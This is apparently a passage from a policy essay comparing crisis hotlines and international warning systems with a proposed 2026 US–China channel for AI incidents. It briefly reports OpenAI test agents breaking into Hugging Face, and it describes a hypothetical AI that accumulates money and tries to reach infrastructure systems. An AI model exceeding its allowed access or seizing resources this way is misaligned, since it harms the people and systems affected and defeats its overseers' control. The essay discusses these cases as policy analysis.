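All six governments command their own armed forces, yet none of the three lines worked reliably, so that command is not enough to make a hotline reliable. The calls that were answered suggest that a hotline also needs someone with authority to reply, a shared wish to stop, and a habit of using the line.

A hotline's success seems to depend mostly on whether both sides want to stop or avoid a conflict. The Indian and Pakistani generals had the same line and the same powers on 7 May 2025 as on 10 May. Pakistan refused to talk on the first day because it intended to retaliate, but three days later both governments were ready to stop. Milley's call in 2020 also succeeded because the Chinese wanted to end the danger he was calling about.

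How long an answer takes depends mostly on the authority of the person answering. The DGMOs could agree on a time for the ceasefire in one call because they passed orders to the forces involved and their governments had already decided to stop fighting. A Chinese general without approved talking points has to wait for them, even if he wants the crisis to end.

Habit is the weakest of the three. Because of the Tuesday calls, Indian and Pakistani officers were used to dealing with each other in a week when their governments were barely willing to. But North Korean officials had also been answering twice a day until their leaders told them to stop, and India kept quiet about its missile despite years of weekly calls.

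Freeman and McFarland cite a suggestion from Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, that Washington and Beijing use text instead of voice and add a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. This could ease the problem of authority, because a duty officer in Beijing could confirm within minutes that a warning had arrived while the leadership considered its answer. It would not help if the leadership had ordered the officer to ignore the message.

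## Warning systems with many members or private operators

More than a hundred governments belong to systems for warning each other about reactor accidents and epidemics. Companies run many of the reactors, and the first person to notice a new disease is usually a hospital doctor. These systems work some of the time, so a warning channel does not need exactly two members, both in direct control of the danger. When the systems fail, the failure often begins inside one country, before any message reaches a foreign government.

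### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, and Swedish diplomats began asking questions in Moscow. The Soviet government admitted the accident on television that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

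Five months after the Chernobyl accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body linked to the United Nations, adopted a convention on early notification. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) requires a state to give notice of an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, has crossed or may cross a border, and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it meets this test. The convention covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport and power sources on spacecraft. It does not list nuclear weapons, so a government may report an accident with one but doesn't have to. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow covers accidents with nuclear weapons, but only for those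 two countries.

The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the news on to the others. The state must send further details as they become available, including what is escaping, which way the wind is blowing and what the authorities are doing to protect people. It must also give the cause, which may be "assumed or established", so officials can send a warning before they have established what went wrong. Every member must name a contact point that is available at any hour.

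The convention sets no penalty for failing to give a warning. Members that disagree about its meaning must first try to settle the dispute themselves. If they haven't done so after a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of those procedures. This process might settle an argument about blame, but it would be far too slow to make a reluctant government issue a warning.

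A state must give notice of accidents at plants owned by "persons or legal entities" under its jurisdiction, just as it must for accidents at its own plants. Each government therefore needs domestic laws that require its companies to report accidents to it.

### From a company to a foreign government

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tested the whole warning chain on 11 March 2011. A private company, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owned the plant, and Japanese law required it to report specified failures to the government immediately.

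| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:46 p.m. | A huge earthquake strikes off the coast |
| About 3:35 p.m. | The largest tsunami wave reaches the plant |
| 3:42 p.m. | TEPCO notifies the government that the plant has lost its main power supply |
| 4:45 p.m. | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm that emergency cooling is working at two reactors |
| 7:03 p.m. | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
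| By 8:45 p.m. | The IAEA announces that Japan has told it of a heightened alert at the plant |

The company told its government within minutes of the wave, but the rest of the world found out roughly five hours later. The IAEA had heard about the earthquake from its own seismic safety centre by about 4:15 p.m. and had contacted Tokyo without waiting for a notice.

The later reports were worse. A hydrogen explosion wrecked one reactor building the next afternoon, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan learned of it from television more than an hour later. TEPCO acknowledged only in May that three reactor cores had melted, and it admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". In April 2011 the company released thousands of tonnes of contaminated water into the sea to make room for water that was far more radioactive, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned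 it.

The two accidents suggest that state ownership is neither necessary for a prompt warning nor enough to produce one. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl and said nothing until the Swedes asked. The first report on Fukushima went out quickly, even though a private company owned the plant, because a law made clear when a report was required. Japan was an easy case in one respect, because the world had watched the tsunami and nobody could have hidden that something was wrong. The private operator mattered more over the following weeks, when the government could tell its neighbours only what TEPCO had told it.

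### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations of 2005 apply a similar chain to epidemics. They bind 196 parties, nearly every state. They took effect in 2007, four years after China had been slow to report SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. A doctor or laboratory tells the local health office, which tells the national authorities. Each country's contact point, available at all times, then notifies the World Health Organization, which informs other governments.

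The regulations include a test for deciding what to report. Four diseases always count: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new type of human influenza. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

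If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For example, a hospital might have a dozen patients with severe pneumonia whose cause its laboratory can't identify. The illness is serious and unusual, so officials must report it even if they have no evidence that it spreads between people.

The 24 hours begin once the national authorities have assessed the event, and they have up to 48 hours to assess urgent reports. Neither period includes time lost while a local official hesitates to report the event to them.

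Hesitation of that kind seems to have delayed the warning from Wuhan, where COVID-19 was first identified. Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor there, reported several unusual pneumonia cases to the local authorities on 27 December 2019. The WHO found out on 31 December, when its office in China noticed a public statement on the city health commission's website. According to the WHO's timeline, it asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Police in Wuhan reprimanded another doctor, Li Wenliang, on 3 January for warning his colleagues.

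The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel, set up at the request of its member states, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have done so by 22 January. The panel also criticized the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen. An earlier notice from China would have helped the countries ready to act on it, but the others did little in February even though they had been warned.

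The regulations set no penalty for failing to report, and other governments often punish countries that do. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa. Officials must predict such restrictions to answer the fourth question in the test, so a government may know when it sends a notice that doing so will hurt its economy.

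The regulations partly make up for a government's silence by letting the WHO act on reports from journalists, doctors or other countries and ask that government to confirm them. The WHO learned of the Wuhan cases this way. A leaders' hotline has no equivalent, since it carries only what each side chooses to send.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries comply. They also require each country to name an authority to oversee how it applies the rules. They kept the 24-hour rule but added no penalty for breaking it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so it is not bound by them.

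### Cyber incidents

Hacking is harder to warn about than a nuclear accident, because the government on the other end of the line may have ordered the attack. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout, and nobody suspected the Soviet Union of spreading it on purpose.

The United Nations keeps a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. Each country can name diplomats, technical experts or both. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the idea of national contacts to a 2013 report by a group of government experts. Member states agreed to set up the directory in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024, when 92 of them had named contacts. More than 120 had done so by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

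Every six months the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs e-mails all the contacts and asks them to reply within 48 hours. An official gave delegates the results of the second test, held on 10 December 2024, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) contains a transcript. Of 281 people in 112 countries, 179 replied in time, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. Everyone answered in 46 countries, some did in another 46, and nobody did in 20. The official apologised for holding the test so close to Christmas and asked delegates to save the office's address so that its messages would not go to junk mail.

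Within two days, 64 per cent of the directory's contacts had acknowledged an e-mail. At least one person replied in 82 per cent of countries, and a government needs only one person to pick up a warning. That is respectable for a directory seven months old. But the Moscow–Washington operators exchange a test message every hour, and a serious cyberattack can do most of its damage in less than two days.

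In March 2025 the contacts also practised with a fictional incident in three-hour online sessions scheduled for different time zones. The exercise was only in English because the organisers lacked the money and staff for interpreters.

These tests can show whether a message from a neutral UN office gets through, but they can't show whether a government would write to a rival it suspected, or believe the answer. When member states met in New York on 23 July 2026, Argentina's delegate said that success would depend on countries having enough confidence to use the directory when circumstances require it, as well as on regular tests, according to the machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The meeting date comes from UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026).

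Governments have also agreed on very little about what to send. Participation is voluntary, and no rule sets out which incidents call for a message. In 2025, Cuba asked for a protocol on what messages should contain and when to send them. The UN office has circulated a sample form, but Dominioni reports that countries have yet to agree on a standard one. Some countries have objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on what other states do online.

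The people who first notice an attack often work for a company. Uruguay's delegate pointed out at the July meeting that non-governmental operators run much of the infrastructure that countries most need to protect. The European Union had suggested adding companies and other private bodies to the directory, but many countries, including China and the United States according to Dominioni, were cautious about separate contacts for the private sector. A company therefore has to tell its own government, which decides whether to tell anyone else. The route was the same at Fukushima, but the UN arrangement has no equivalent of the 1986 convention's duty to notify.

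Smaller groups may do better. When hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025, partners helped quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. Tonga's delegate credited relationships built before the attack, including a decade of cooperation among the Pacific islands' incident-response teams. Vanuatu's delegate complained that the same handful of officials has to run every new channel, and said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". The European Union sees the directory as most useful where countries have no bilateral or regional contacts, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

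### A leaders' link for more than two

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a system called CATALINK to connect the leaders of several nuclear-armed states at once. It would start with China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. CATALINK is meant to be secure and robust enough to keep working in a severe crisis, when Desmond Ball thought the Moscow–Washington link would fail.

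A shared network would need fewer connections than separate lines between each pair of countries. Five countries need ten such lines, and the nine nuclear-armed states would need 36. On a network, a new member can reach everyone through one connection. A network could also help when a single event alarms several governments. An American missile fired at North Korea from a base in the Midwest would fly over Russia and might also worry China, so Washington would want to give both the same explanation at the same time.

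*China* (Mishra, 2024), the think tank's own interview with Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, contains a serious objection to multilateral lines. Mishra asked whether Beijing's failure to answer its bilateral lines meant that the future lay with multilateral ones. Zhao replied that China so far seems to prefer bilateral channels for "private, substantive exchanges" and multilateral meetings for publicity. When China has no direct line, it tends to find a go-between, as it did when it used Pakistan and Romania to reach Washington before the two governments had formal talks in the early 1970s. Zhao thought that in a crisis involving several rivals, China might well talk to each of them separately.

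Zhao raises this objection as a member of the institute's working group on crisis communications who supports its technical work. China might join CATALINK and still send its important messages through other channels. Zhao also thought that widely supported international norms can gradually influence Chinese policy, so there is some hope that China would eventually use a system that everyone else used. But better equipment won't help if a government has decided not to talk. China closed its hotline with Taiwan in 2016, a year after it opened, because a less friendly party came to power there.

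Other governments have had similar reasons for wanting privacy. In 1962 Kennedy could assure Khrushchev about the missiles in Turkey only because the Turks weren't listening. CATALINK could let two members exchange messages that the others can't read, but for those messages it would be a set of bilateral hotlines on shared equipment.

Governments have found two other ways to include more than two countries in a crisis link. One is to put a whole alliance at one end. Miller describes a line between NATO's secretary general and the Russian defence minister, agreed in December 2003. Its weakness is that the secretary general doesn't command the members' armies and needs their consent before making promises for them. The other is to give an outsider a line to each rival. The United States and India, though friends, set up a secure link in 2015, and Miller thinks it could help Washington calm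 a crisis between India and Pakistan. He adds that it would probably be more useful if Pakistan also had a link to Washington.

### Accidents and confrontations

| System | What triggers a message | Who must report | Time limit | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 nuclear convention | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | The state, including for its companies | "Forthwith" | None, though a dispute may go to arbitration or court |
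| Health regulations | One of four diseases, or two yeses to four questions | The state, through its contact point | 24 hours after assessment | None, but the WHO can act on other reports |
| UN cyber directory | Nothing agreed | Nobody | 48 hours for tests, none for real incidents | None; after a missed test the UN office writes to the country's mission |
| CATALINK (proposed) | A leader's own judgement | Nobody | None | None |

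The two systems that legally require members to report cover dangers that usually aren't weapons, such as radioactive clouds and viruses. These threaten all the neighbouring countries, which need much the same facts to protect themselves, so Japan lost nothing by telling a hundred governments instead of one. Extra members also help, because some have their own instruments or doctors and can detect what a government has failed to report.

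In a confrontation, each extra reader makes a message harder to write. A leader may want to offer a concession that an ally would oppose, or admit a weakness that a third country could exploit. This is a reason to prefer links between pairs of governments, although the evidence is limited because nobody has yet built a leaders' link with many members and tried it in a crisis.

Two rivals can still have a line just for accidents. According to Zhao, American officers who track objects in orbit can use the space hotline to warn their Chinese counterparts that two satellites are about to collide, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. The United States asks for no concession when it sends a warning, and China can check the warning against its own tracking data.

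Before the September 2026 agreement, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a similar division for artificial intelligence in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would limit the channel to shared risks, such as malfunctions and theft by criminals, and deal elsewhere with hostile acts that one side attributes to the other's government. They drew on the nuclear, cyber and health systems but recommended only two members, arguing that a small group needs less coordination and has fewer competing political agendas.

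Officials may not know which kind of incident they are facing. If the power fails across a region, the cause might be a software fault, a criminal gang or a foreign army's hackers, and finding out could take weeks. A government that waits to learn the cause before choosing a channel will send its warning too late to be of much use. The 1986 convention deals with this by having states report the facts first and letting them give an assumed cause, but it covers accidents, where a wrong guess is unlikely to sound like an accusation.

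## The US–China channel for AI incidents

On the night of 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for incidents involving AI. The Chinese government confirmed the plan the next day. Each government devoted a single sentence to the channel, and neither has published any rules for it. Researchers had proposed such channels since at least 2024, in much more detail and usually based on a Cold War model.

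### Proposals from researchers

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, as Biden and Xi had agreed the year before. About three weeks later, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) urged the two governments to borrow from the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement. He thought they could do this without immediately addressing delicate subjects such as export controls on advanced chips. Ruhl, who works at Founders Pledge, acknowledged that the effect of hotlines is hard to measure, a point also made in the organization's review. But he thought leaders needed a quick way to manage an AI accident, whether through a new line or existing ones.

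Ruhl gave two examples. In one, an American military drone in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the drone's behavior is unintended. This resembles Johnson's 1967 message about his carrier planes, because the sender owns the machine and the receiver can watch it. In the other, China learns that a company in a third country has trained a very capable AI, which is now accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to power grids and other critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two have perhaps minutes to act together. Neither of them controls the system, and the third country's government, which might be able to switch it off, is not on the call.

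Ruhl also proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 one, which covered planned missile launches as well as accidents. Each country could tell the other about major training runs and new military systems that use AI. He pointed out that American companies already had to warn their own government under a 2023 executive order, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Notice of a training run would also be harder to check than notice of a missile launch, because satellites can detect a missile but not what a data centre is training.

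After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Karson and Koh recommended a channel modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The State Department, which already runs the American center, would handle the diplomacy, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, or the regulator might take the lead. Karson and Koh chose civilian offices because they expected military ones to be more vulnerable to political quarrels.

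The existing US–China defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people at either end may not know enough about AI to judge how serious an incident is. The proposed channel would carry technical facts about an incident and leave out arguments over blame. Participation would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working.

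Karson and Koh recognised that Beijing might ask for concessions for taking part, as it had with earlier arrangements. They thought the best protection was for both governments to be about equally worried about AI. They saw signs of this in the Trump administration's closer oversight of advanced models after Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, and in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan is decent evidence that Chinese officials take AI accidents seriously, but weaker evidence that they would tell Washington about one.

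The same institute also proposed regular meetings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, modeled these on the maritime safety talks that the two countries' armed forces agreed to in 1998, rather than on anything from the Cold War. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, write procedures for notices, and review each incident afterwards. Existing military lines would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

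Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both benefit. The maritime talks partly support this argument, since they resumed after China broke them off over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A review group can survive an interruption like that, but an incident line would fail if an incident happened while it was suspended.

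Two other proposals came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, from members of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He was worried about defensive software that responds to suspicious activity automatically. For example, an American system could detect an intruder and disable a Chinese server. A Chinese system could then classify this as an attack and retaliate before anyone in either capital knew what had happened. The hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

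A message could be worth sending even while the sender is still investigating, although a useful message normally needs an informed sender. The other side would learn that nobody in authority has claimed the attack and that more information is coming.

The more serious difficulty is speed, because automated exchanges might move too fast for people to intervene, as Jiang himself warns. Instead of a channel, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a rule that only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted similar red lines and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for different amounts of autonomy.

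These rules are closer to Cold War arms control than to the hotline. They would still make a hotline more useful, because waiting for a person to decide leaves more time for a message to arrive. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### How the trade negotiators took it up

The official talks grew out of the Beijing summit of May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said within four to eight weeks they would probably begin discussing a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

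On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang in rooms lent by JPMorgan at its Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented the proposal as a way of communicating, well short of a treaty, and said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said that export controls on chips were not up for discussion, although reopening them had been Beijing's most persistent request.

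Bessent later told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline. He wanted them to work out protocols for major risks such as rogue agents and non-state actors, including hackers, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. China was slower to commit. Its official account the day after the talks listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

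On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesperson called the Manhattan meeting the first US–China dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the channel came out of trade talks rather than from the diplomats and technical agencies Karson and Koh had in mind. The advantage was that Bessent and He were already meeting regularly and had direct access to their leaders. The drawback is that the same two people also deal with disputes over tariffs and chips.

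The Chinese technology site Huxiu offered a more dramatic explanation for the agreement. Its *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. During the war with Iran that spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine information about the ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis.

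The writer links the ship incident to the talks because the talks took place two days after CNN's report. Neither government has done so, and Bessent had been planning AI talks since May, so the incident probably had little effect on their timing. The case is still useful because it shows how an AI error could have led to a clash without any system escaping or attacking anything.

### The two announcements

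The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit appeared late Friday evening in Washington, and the Chinese text followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
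| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "AI" in its own text. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

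For now the two names seem to mean the same thing. They could cause trouble once officials start drafting rules, because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official might report a fault in an ordinary model that controls a power station, and an American official might reply that it was not an SI incident. A sentence in an annex stating that the two terms are equivalent would prevent this.

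Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident under either name. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people were comparing the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", though it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) is just as brief. The Chinese negotiators apparently ran short of time, and one of the people involved told Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, that the two countries had left the specifics for November.

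### November

Bessent and Greer spoke to Vice Premier He by video on 6 November. The Chinese side complained about new American trade restrictions. Xinhua's summary of the call, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI.

Four days later, in a speech in New York, Bessent tied the dialogue to Trump's coming visit to Shenzhen, where Xi would host a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A longer version, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides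 to compare ways of evaluating advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command.

The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, but Trump and Xi still met three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The statements about AI were also friendly, but none made progress on the channel.

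- Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.
- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
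- Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent's claim is closer to Sisson's and Jiang's proposals than to an incident channel, and it has the problem Jiang foresaw. In the same interview, Bessent applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" military operations, which would leave out a great deal. Xi's words in the Chinese account were more general and didn't mention armed forces. The two governments may well agree on the principle. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new statement seems to extend that agreement, though it's unclear how far.

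It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the next exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the next round was set for that month (Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). Nobody has reported a result or a working line.

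### What counts as an incident

The American proposal of September would cover incidents that amount to national security events. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree mainly over who decides which incidents qualify, because China wants an equal say and worries that Washington will set the threshold by itself. Christopher LaRoche has also pointed out the lack of shared criteria in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

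American and Chinese officials could both apply the phrase "national security event" in good faith and still disagree about which incidents to report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was to blame and that AI companies must answer for what they do. An American official who agreed could treat the break-in as a matter for the two companies and not tell Beijing. A Chinese official might think that agents capable of breaking into one platform could break into others, and that China should have been told at once.

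Karson and Koh define an incident more precisely, as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not qualify. The false report about the Chinese ship probably would not either, because although it put lives at risk, cancelling one operation was enough to deal with it. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have needed to explain the mistake urgently, first to the crew and then to Beijing.

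The four questions in the health regulations could serve as a model for deciding which AI incidents to report. An AI version might ask whether the system is still running outside its developer's control, whether it could affect computers in the other country, and whether anyone there needs to act within a day. If the answer to at least two were yes, the government would send a message. Officials could still answer dishonestly, but they could no longer say they had understood the rule differently.

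The two governments have to settle more than the definition. Yuyuan Tantian's (玉渊谭天) *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would make the AI channel stricter than the nuclear and health systems. An American government would probably refuse one, since Karson and Koh want participation to be voluntary and Bessent ruled out anything like a treaty. Yuyuan Tantian speaks at most for people close to the Chinese negotiators, who may not insist on a penalty.

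EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Staffing could decide how fast the channel works, because an alert that arrives at night needs a single office to handle it. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry is responsible for AI, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it, and the Treasury has been doing the negotiating.

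### Enthusiasts and doubters

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, favours starting small. The published agreement is very limited, which may be why both governments accepted it. ABC News reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

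In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, which designed CATALINK, wanted Washington and Beijing to form a "habit of talking" before they needed it. India and Pakistan's weekly calls showed that such a habit does not guarantee an answer. The exchange of AI testing methods that Bessent described might supply the routine messages. Officials who have compared notes on a test every month would at least know each other's names and technical vocabulary when something went wrong.

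Some members of Trump's administration distrust the broader project. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, supported the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology (Stan). His objection would apply to the third item on Yuyuan Tantian's agenda, which was to place the discussion in a broader framework and let more countries be heard, but not to a two-country line for warnings. Karson and Koh would also oppose that item, for different reasons.

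Competition gives both governments another reason for caution. On 8 September American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. China rejected the accusation but still came to Manhattan. In November Bessent was still calling for an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said hackers were using. A Chinese official may wonder whether the United States would use a frank report about a faulty model to make further accusations.

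AsiaOne also cites Carla Freeman, who doubts that anyone in Beijing would answer in time, given what happened to earlier calls. Jiang's hotline would be especially likely to have this problem because it would link armed forces. A civilian line that carries only technical facts has a better chance of a timely answer, though a Chinese engineer would still need permission to admit a fault to a foreign government.

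Abiri welcomed the agreement as a good first step but objected that incident notices are sent only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He is right about the channel's limits, but they are a rather weak argument against having one. Notice of the Chernobyl accident would have helped Sweden even though it could not have saved the reactor. Rules on release would also be much harder to agree on, because Trump has said that he opposes strong regulation meant to control the technology and would not allow it.

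### The terms of 1963 and 2026

The memorandum of June 1963 is short, but it contains a good deal more than the two announcements.

| Term | Direct Communications Link, 1963 | AI incident channel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A signed memorandum with a technical annex | One sentence in each government's list of results |
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union | The United States and China |
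| Who communicates | The two heads of government | Not published |
| Occasion | A "time of emergency", undefined | An "SI incident" or "AI incident", undefined |
| Duty to send a message | None | None published |
| Duty to deliver it | Promptly, to the head of government | Not published |
| Deadline for a reply | None | None published |
| Availability | Continuous | Not published |
| Medium | Text, by teleprinter | Not published |
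| Route and backup | A cable through four named cities between the capitals, and a radio circuit through Tangier | Not published |
| Equipment and cost | Divided between the two governments item by item | Not published |
| Related talks | None | A dialogue on risks and benefits |

The 1963 hotline also lacked a precise rule for when to use it, but this did little harm because the sender would be a president or premier, who could decide for himself what counted as an emergency. The AI channel will probably connect officials of much lower rank. Without a written rule, a duty officer who sees an alarming report would have to ask a superior whether it justifies using the channel, and in Beijing that question may have to pass through many levels of authority.

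In this respect the channel is closer to the 1971 accidents agreement, which lists events to report. Washington and Moscow reached that agreement eight years after they agreed to set up the hotline, while Washington and Beijing are trying to set up a line and agree on what to report at the same time, before they have any experience of using it.

The last column may have empty cells only because the work is unfinished. In 1963 the two governments took 11 weeks to get from an agreement in principle to a signed memorandum, and another ten to open the link. By early December 2026, ten weeks had passed since Xi's visit, so by that standard the AI channel was not yet late. But the negotiators of 1963 had only the link to discuss, while Bessent's plans for the November dialogue also included model testing and human control. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami,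 where they already have the trade truce and tariff cuts to discuss.

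## Whether an AI channel lacks the setting of 1963

In June 1967 Johnson could tell Kosygin what his carrier planes were doing because the navy told him where they were going and could call them back. An American president would find it much harder to write such a message about an AI model. Private companies build and run the models, and the government may not know that one has misbehaved until its developer reports it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy that nobody can recall. A model can also do damage that nobody ordered while carrying out a harmless task.

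Much of this objection comes from people who want a channel. Ruhl imagined a dangerous system that belonged to a company in a third country. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home, and that a government that knows too little about what its own companies are doing could cause confusion abroad. Sisson warns that a country under attack may struggle to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental, and Jiang warns that automated exchanges may be too fast for people to interrupt. Karson and Koh would still start work on a channel now, because it takes time to negotiate and AI is advancing quickly.

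The objection combines five claims, about the number of parties, control, knowledge of the event, attribution and speed. Two events of 2026 show that some of these claims are much stronger than others.

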